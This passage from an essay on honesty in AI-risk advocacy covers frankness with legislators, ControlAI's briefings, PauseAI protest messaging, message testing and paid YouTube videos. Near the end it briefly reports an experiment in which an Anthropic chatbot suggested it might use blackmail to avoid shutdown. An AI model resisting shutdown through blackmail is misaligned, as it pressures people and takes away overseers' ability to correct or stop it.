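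Habryka gave an example from a 2023 Senate hearing. Senator Gary Peters mentioned "various catastrophic projections" and asked what risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, said it was a difficult question and he didn't know, then recommended audits and tracking of computing power. Habryka believed Matheny was much more worried than this suggested, and noted that people considered Matheny one of the more open figures in the field.

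Arthur Conmy thought this was unfair, because the senator's question had ended up being about timing. Ben Pace replied that the two witnesses before Matheny had both addressed apocalyptic risks, so the subject was clear. He called the answer hiding rather than lying, and Conmy mostly came to agree. The commenters were inferring Matheny's private opinion, so the case doesn't prove that he misled anyone. But it does show that politicians are poorly protected if advocates only promise to be honest when asked. An advocate can truthfully say "I don't know" about almost any forecast, and a legislator who has never heard of AI takeover won't know to ask about it.

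Tyre suggested that Matheny could instead have said that forecasting is very difficult and he couldn't speak with confidence, but that after following the subject for years he found the catastrophic concerns credible. This answer is just as uncertain as the one he gave, but the senator would have learned much more from it. Tyre advised anyone who might face the question to prepare an honest reply.

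Tyre was more troubled by the pressure that silent advocates put on others. Established policy people told him that clumsy newcomers could ruin a proposal for everyone. A congressional staffer might listen politely to an amateur, laugh about the meeting over drinks, and then dismiss the same idea when a respected think tank brings it six months later. Tyre thought this danger was real, but he suspected that fear of it makes everyone say the same cautious things, which keeps the Overton window where it is. He had also heard, second-hand, of someone in Washington who lost standing after admitting to fearing AI takeover. Since the policy people had far more experience of government than he did, he wished they would be more open but chose not to punish them for following a different standard.

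### Whether frankness persuades politicians

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Yudkowsky's coauthor, thinks these fears are out of date. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he recalls a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The most serious risk they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians with nuclear material. The official replied with bigger worries, including a superintelligence that could wipe everyone out, in a process that might begin within three years.

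Soares's other evidence was the response to the blunt book he had written with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. Soares also reported that few celebrities answered his cold emails, most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. This suggests that many powerful people will listen to talk of extinction, but that the politicians among them still keep their views quiet.

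Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares says it more or less required annual safety reports, which understates the bill, at least in its earlier form. According to *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, companies would have had to protect their models from theft, be able to shut them down, and test whether the models could help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out huge cyberattacks or go rogue.

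Soares had advised the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. His friend, who helped write the bill, thought the veto proved Soares wrong, because a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares pointed to Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance, who had talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry or a favor to its biggest companies. He concluded that politicians had not understood that extinction was the issue. He argued that people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and that listeners notice the mismatch. He admitted that the veto was consistent with both his explanation and his friend's.

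In the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one commenter took Soares to mean that advocates should always describe the issue as they see it, regardless of the listener. The commenter called the strong version of this obviously false, arguing that a stricter SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and would not have won over the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it. Soares answered that he had wanted a bill that openly addressed a danger described by scientists and industry leaders, with provisions to match, rather than the same bill with a few more restrictions. He recalled expecting such a bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he warned that this might be hindsight.

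That answer is a large concession, because an advocate who only wanted to pass the bill would have had a reason to ignore his advice. But an advocate can fit a pitch to a listener without hiding anything. They can start with bioweapons because a senator sits on a health committee, and still say before leaving that AI takeover worries them more.

The same commenter thought politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that congressional staff had already received him well in 2023. In a footnote to his essay, he passed on his friend's caution that frankness might not have worked in 2023, even though it worked in 2025.

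People who try to be more open about their fears can also overcorrect and claim more certainty than they have. Soares complained that people get caught up in arguing whether the risk is 25% or 90%, and then sound unsure when an official asks how bad things are. He wanted them to start with what they are sure of, which is that the race is reckless and should stop. One commenter who put the risk at 25% said they could not honestly tell people this, because a badly designed stop could make things worse. They compared it to leftists in Iran who were right that the Shah's regime had to go, but got something they did not want. Soares agreed that nobody should pretend to be certain. To be honest, this commenter would have to give both their 25% estimate and their doubts about stopping.

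Frankness can also spread a mistaken fear. In September 2026, as Willison (2026) reported, a former Anthropic employee said that many researchers there believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The software engineer Bryan Cantrill responded by describing how he had once caused needless panic among less technical friends, and warned against repeating the mistake. He may be right that the prediction is poorly supported, but outsiders can't check researchers' reasons for such a belief if the researchers keep it to themselves.

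### ControlAI's briefings

By February 2026, Alfour could cite results from the plan he had designed for ControlAI, which was to brief legislators directly on extinction risk and on laws that might prevent it. He argued that for ten years the AI safety community had kept finding alternatives to telling people about extinction, a tendency he called the Spectre. A worried investor could fund Anthropic, an engineer could join a company's safety team, and a policy expert could join a think tank that almost never mentioned extinction. Each choice was defensible and let people keep their friends and status, but meanwhile most politicians heard nothing about the risk. Alfour acknowledged that ControlAI had itself begun with short campaigns on other subjects, including deepfakes.

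Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of superintelligence and extinction. In little more than a year, it briefed over 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. Alfour also credited the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

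A critic checked the list of 112 legislators and found that about 35 were among the 650 members of the House of Commons. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic then picked five of the MPs at random and searched for what they had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and the climate effects of datacenters. The critic also doubted that the debates in the Lords meant much, since the Lords debate several subjects every working day.

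Others were more impressed, including the director of a French organization that does similar work. Alfour had called persuasion the easiest step, because lawmakers already care about staying alive. But one commenter thought that, unlike signing a vague statement, passing a law that would cost companies a lot of money would require lawmakers to be persuaded of the worldview behind it.

Dozens of politicians put their names to the campaign, which refutes the claim that politicians cannot hear about extinction without dismissing the speaker. The figures don't show that frankness works better than a milder message. If every supporter came from a briefing, up to three in four of the lawmakers briefed signed, but lawmakers who accept such a meeting are probably already sympathetic. Another commenter asked how much effort each signature took, which would help in judging whether ControlAI could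 win a majority. The figures also don't count any lawmakers who were polite in the meeting but took the subject less seriously afterwards.

The critic came closest to a comparison, finding that 33 MPs had signed a different motion on AI that February, and concluded that a fair number of MPs simply dislike AI and will sign things that oppose it. ControlAI could run a better test by choosing 300 lawmakers at random and offering half of them a briefing on extinction and the other half one on bioweapons. The same staff would give both briefings and ask for the same law. A year later, ControlAI could compare how many in each group had agreed to meet, signed, raised the subject in a speech or voted for a bill.

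The critic objected that Alfour had called his own method superior and treated those who chose other work as morally compromised, so Alfour needed to show that his method worked better. Alfour replied that he was writing mainly for people who value honesty for its own sake. In his view, someone who fears extinction and works in AI policy is being dishonest if they don't make that fear abundantly clear, whether or not it wins votes. That reply doesn't show that his method works better, and ControlAI's figures can't show it either. But the figures do suggest that, at least in Britain, telling politicians about extinction harms an advocate less than the experts had predicted.

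## Whether campaigns may simplify, alarm or lead with other harms

An advocate may get half an hour with a legislator, but a passerby reads a protest sign in a second or two. Campaigners who address the public therefore have to decide what to leave out before anyone can ask them a question.

*Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, published by the LessWrong user jacobjacob in October 2023, is a conversation about this problem. Elmore organizes protests for an AI pause, and Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Both had attended a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office the month before. Miles's sign read only "Careful Now", partly because he wasn't sure what else he could fully endorse that would fit on a sign.

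Elmore argued that people don't qualify every statement in ordinary speech, and that listeners cope. The slogan "Pause AI" leaves out how long the pause would last and how governments would enforce it, but in her view it is still true. Miles worried that people might take it as a call to stop all AI, including narrow systems that could save lives. Elmore replied that she did want to pause development and deployment, and that developers should have to prove their systems safe first.

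Miles also said it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy that he thought had at least a 20% chance of making things worse. That seems too strict, since people vote and march on less certainty than that. Elmore later mentioned a harder case, a fellow organizer who wasn't sure a pause would be good but was more confident that campaigning for one would be. Passersby know that a two-word sign leaves out details, but they assume that the person holding it wants the policy, which may not be true of this organizer.

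Elmore said she was not very concerned if people came away with a view of AI that was biased toward danger, because she was warning them about the problem she considered most serious. This bias may do little harm on a protest sign, since people expect protesters to give one side, but it does more harm in a text that looks like a full account of events.

Miles was more worried about what campaigning does to the campaigner. Someone phrases a claim a certain way because it persuades people, forgets why, and comes to believe the distorted version. He doubted that "human hardware" could keep persuasion and truth-seeking apart, which is close to Yudkowsky's argument about corrupted hardware. Elmore thought people could switch between the two, and that rationalists were often paranoid about it.

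### The Pentagon announcement

Four months later, Elmore had to defend her own announcement of a protest at OpenAI. She had planned a general protest for February 12, 2024. In January, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, the rules for customers of its public services, and *TIME* reported that the company would take the Pentagon as a client. Elmore made ending that relationship the protest's immediate demand, alongside its larger demand for a pause. Her announcement urged people to tell OpenAI "Stop working with the Pentagon!" and accused the company of revising its ethical boundaries out of convenience.

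The work involved developing open-source cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI was also in talks about helping to prevent suicide among veterans. Its policy still prohibited customers from using its services to harm people or develop weapons. Elmore mentioned none of this in the announcement.

She did correct another error. She had written that OpenAI changed its charter, which sets out its mission, when it had changed only its usage policy. She was horrified, spent hours tracking down where the mistake appeared, and told the protesters about it.

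Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, argued in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (2024) that the corrected text was still deceptive because readers would think OpenAI had rewritten its rules so that it could do military work. In fact, the old policy covered only its public services, and the company could always have made a separate agreement with the Pentagon. The day after the protest, Samin spoke to three participants who were surprised to learn what the military work was. He also described three or four pro-Palestinian activists who had come because they opposed military AI that might help Israel.

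Elmore said she had not expected people to assume the work involved weapons. She and her proofreaders had thought about the issue for so long that they had forgotten how a newcomer would read the text. She objected to any work with the military, however harmless, because it would make further military work easier to start. She had left out the details partly because advocates can't keep adding text. She later agreed that she should have removed the language implying hypocrisy, and said she had missed it in the rush to correct the first mistake.

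Lack of space is a weak excuse, because Elmore's announcement ran to three paragraphs and included a passage on people who find meaning in their jobs. Samin had messaged her on January 31 with an alternative that kept her foot in the door in under thirty words: OpenAI says it is working with DARPA on cybersecurity, nobody knows whether it is also working on weapons, and its governance would not stop it from doing so.

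It is much less clear whether Elmore meant to mislead anyone. Because he had warned her, Samin thought she probably knew how people would read the text. Elmore said she had found his criticism confusing and thought he was arguing that cybersecurity work was acceptable. According to Samin, she had also told him that she would not say anything technically false. That is the wizard's code, and the corrected sentences about the Pentagon arguably follow it.

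A commenter named Jason found the text "significantly misleading" because an ordinary reader would assume that work for the Pentagon was military in the usual sense, especially as the sentence about it came straight after one about warfare. He gave no opinion on whether the text was deceptive, because that would mean judging its author's intent. His verdict is the best supported in the discussion. He added that a reader who concludes that both sides are spinning the facts will probably do nothing, which usually helps the more powerful side.

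Samin cited Yudkowsky's 2008 essay and compared the reasoning behind such messages to what led to FTX. He wanted the effective altruism community to create safeguards, such as having outsiders check the final version of public statements. Elmore replied that her organization, PauseAI US, did not belong to that community and would not submit to its safeguards, though she admitted falling short of her own standards of accuracy. She had a point, since a protest group's duty to be truthful is to the public, not to a movement it hasn't joined. She could still have used outside readers, and she said she would have her first employee check all communications.

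Samin also proposed a test for organizers: supporters should become more likely to come as they learn more about the situation. The announcement failed this test, because his housemate had wanted to attend but lost interest after hearing the details.

The test can wrongly fail an honest campaign for a treaty, because some supporters will leave when they find out what the treaty would cost, and organizers can't be expected to avoid that. The test can also let a lie through, because someone who came to protest an invented accident might be even keener to protest after learning about a worse real one. A commenter who writes legal briefs suggested asking whether an opponent could reply with one true sentence that would make reasonable readers feel misled, which avoids both problems. OpenAI, for example, could have replied that it was helping with open-source security and suicide prevention.

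OpenAI has since moved closer to what Elmore feared. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril on defenses against drones. By 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a deal to license ChatGPT to the Pentagon, and a boycott campaign had counted more than 700,000 new pledges to delete the app. Both deals support Elmore's fear, but they don't make her February 2024 announcement more accurate. People who concluded from it that OpenAI was building military AI had no good evidence for that at the time. If Elmore had presented her fear as a prediction, the announcement would have been honest and she could now point to it.

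### Campaigning on a harm that is not the main concern

The pro-Palestinian protesters came because of an issue that mattered less to the organizers than extinction did. Public opinion research gives campaigners a reason to seek out such issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children mobilized people most, while messages about extinction mobilized them least in every demographic group. The paper recommends leading with everyday harms to build public demand for regulation.

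Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, ran a larger experiment and published the results in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. The researchers tested 11 arguments, according to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). Environmental harms came first on the researchers' index with a score of 100, and extinction came last with 14. Job losses scored 58 and damage to relationships 38. Anger predicted action better than fear did.

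A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the index to the strongest argument. If so, the scores compare the arguments with one another but don't show how many people each one moved. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so some of the willingness was genuine, though signing a petition takes less effort than joining a campaign. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the risk that messages which work in an experiment won't mobilize anyone outside it. The proposal also names the Climate Emergency Fund, which funds campaigns against datacenters, among the lab's donors. Another group should repeat the experiment before campaigners rely on it, though this is no reason to reject the data.

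Hoes and Gilardi tested a different worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. An advocate can therefore mention both kinds of harm. The two sets of results are compatible, because people can become more worried about extinction and still see nothing they could do about it.

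ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* advises people to begin with concerns the listener already has, and suggests comparing AI with climate change. Starting there isn't dishonest if the conversation goes on to extinction. A campaign that never mentions extinction is harder to judge, as ControlAI found with its early campaign against deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people).

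In the debate after Alfour's essay on the Spectre, Oliver Habryka called ControlAI's deepfakes campaign misleading. He said it greatly exaggerated the problem, cherry-picked statistics and relied on atmosphere instead of arguments. He also suspected bad faith, guessing that ControlAI mostly wanted to slow AI down and did not really think deepfakes were so terrible.

Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone. He pointed to its claims that deepfakes help people commit fraud and make sexual images of others without their consent, and that one photograph or ten seconds of audio is enough to make a deepfake. He said most people find such images abhorrent, whatever they think about extinction. He asked Habryka which passages exaggerated the problem, and invited him to argue that strict regulation of deepfakes would do more harm than good.

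Habryka did not identify a false statistic in the exchange, so the charge of exaggeration remains unproven. He also suspected ControlAI's motives, and only the people there can say whether they would have wanted the same law if AI posed no risk of extinction. If they would have, they led with a harm they believed in, but if they thought the harm was too small to justify the law, they were feigning concern even if every statistic was correct. Alfour has also written that ControlAI ran its early campaigns "to get things going funding-wise" and talked about extinction during the same period. By the standard he applies to others, ControlAI's honesty depends on how plainly it talked about extinction.

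The same question separates two advocates who join a protest against a datacenter. One fears extinction but also thinks datacenters use too much water, and so can honestly hand out leaflets about water. The other thinks the water use is trivial and joins only because any obstacle to AI is welcome. That advocate could still protest alongside the neighbors and give a different reason for being there. Bello (2026) does this in *Mobilising against two existential threats*, which openly proposes targeting datacenters to fight both climate change and AI.

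Leading with another harm also has a practical drawback, because a campaign can win what it asked for without reducing the main danger. According to Waging Nonviolence, campaigners in Uruguay discovered that Google planned to cool a datacenter with two million gallons of drinking water a day. Google agreed to make the project smaller and cool it without water, and the project went ahead. This was a success for people who cared about water, but someone who had joined to slow down AI would have gained very little.

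Miles also told Elmore that if an advocate gives three arguments, opponents can answer the weakest and appear to have won. He thought warnings about superintelligence lose force when they come with complaints that people could have made about the internet. Elmore agreed this might be true in a debate but doubted it was true of a public campaign, where different people have different reasons for supporting a pause.

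### Message tests and paid videos

Some advocates test messages to find out whether people understand them. Others, like Social Change Lab, test which messages make people act. The second kind of test can lead campaigners toward manipulation without anyone intending it, because it measures whether a message moves people to act, not whether it gives them good reasons to. For example, a campaign that kept whichever messages made people angriest would tend to discard the more careful drafts.

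Advocates face similar pressure in online video. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that AI safety groups had begun paying popular creators. ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views since the start of 2025, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 media projects. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required its creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

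Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the fellows about a video that had flopped. It covered an experiment in which a chatbot made by Anthropic suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Viewers could learn what the experiment involved, but many more people probably saw only the title and could easily have taken it for a report of a real killing.

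Spartz has since turned to stories about how AI might take over, which he said evoke "the most primal caveman emotion." Fear is a reasonable response to a real danger, and a story can help people imagine one. But a story alone, like the coffin on the leaflet, gives them no reason to think the danger is likely.

Sponsorship can mislead viewers when the presenter doesn't share the sponsor's belief. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science channel, *SciShow*, that received 1.8 million views. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wanted to expose his audience to a range of views, and that he leaned toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers who trust Green may take a sponsored warning as his own opinion. He was more open than most presenters would be, because he stated his doubts publicly, but people who saw only the episode would not have read them.

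Some advocates have tried to persuade people efficiently without giving up honesty. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a post by Samin from October 2025, presents a chatbot that tries to work out what a person is missing about the danger of extinction and explain it. Its makers advertised it and tracked the responses. A guide published the following month, *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat*, recommends the same approach in conversation. It tells readers to use valid arguments, admit uncertainty and retract anything that turns out to be even slightly wrong. It also argues that honesty is strategic, because AI companies have far more money to spend on misleading arguments and their critics can win only if the truth is on the critics' side.

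That is good advice, but the guide doesn't suggest that advocates reconsider whether they are right about AI. It tells them to assume that a person who doesn't expect AI to kill everyone is smart but unaware of some facts, and it suggests reconsidering only whether they have misjudged the listener or chosen the wrong words. An advocate could follow every rule in the guide and never learn anything from a listener with a good objection.

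Habryka made a much broader accusation in November 2025, after someone praised the AI safety community's integrity. He replied that people were more likely to meet someone actively trying to mislead them in this community than in political parties, religions or ordinary companies. Of the groups on a list he was given, he thought only AI companies and the US military warranted more suspicion. In his experience, people in AI safety routinely made extensive plans to change what others believed, while members of most other groups did not. He blamed a combination of competence and naive consequentialism.

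One commenter had been in the community for ten years and could not remember seeing such a thing. Another asked whether politicians don't lie all the time. Habryka answered that politicians plan their messages surprisingly little, and that religions put less pressure on individuals than he had seen in AI safety. He gave FTX as an example. He also counted the AI companies as part of the community, estimating that they employ about half its members. His ranking depends heavily on including them, so someone who counts only nonprofits and protest groups could accept everything he said about the companies and still reject it.

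Nobody in the exchange had data that could settle the question. The message tests, paid videos and tracked advertisements show that advocates plan how to change people's beliefs, as most election campaigns do, but not that they plan to deceive. Another participant thought self-deception was the more common problem, because people stop questioning a claim once they see that it is useful.

The commenter with ten years' experience worked for an organization that explains AI to policymakers. It runs many test sessions with volunteers to find out what confuses them. The commenter said the organization also tries to state its real beliefs and uncertainties. It would discuss experimental results that weaken its claims, the commenter said, but would not lead with them when time was short. Habryka said the testing was roughly what he meant, and that most people leave out the honesty.

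The same commenter described testing arguments against AI almost every day by asking whether the same argument, made against social media, would have convinced them that it was imperative to shut social media down. An advocate who thinks social media makes teenagers lonely, but wouldn't ban it for that reason, can't honestly cite loneliness among teenagers who talk to chatbots as a reason to stop AI development. They could cite it as a reason for age limits on chatbots, and argue for a halt on the basis of the danger that made them want one.
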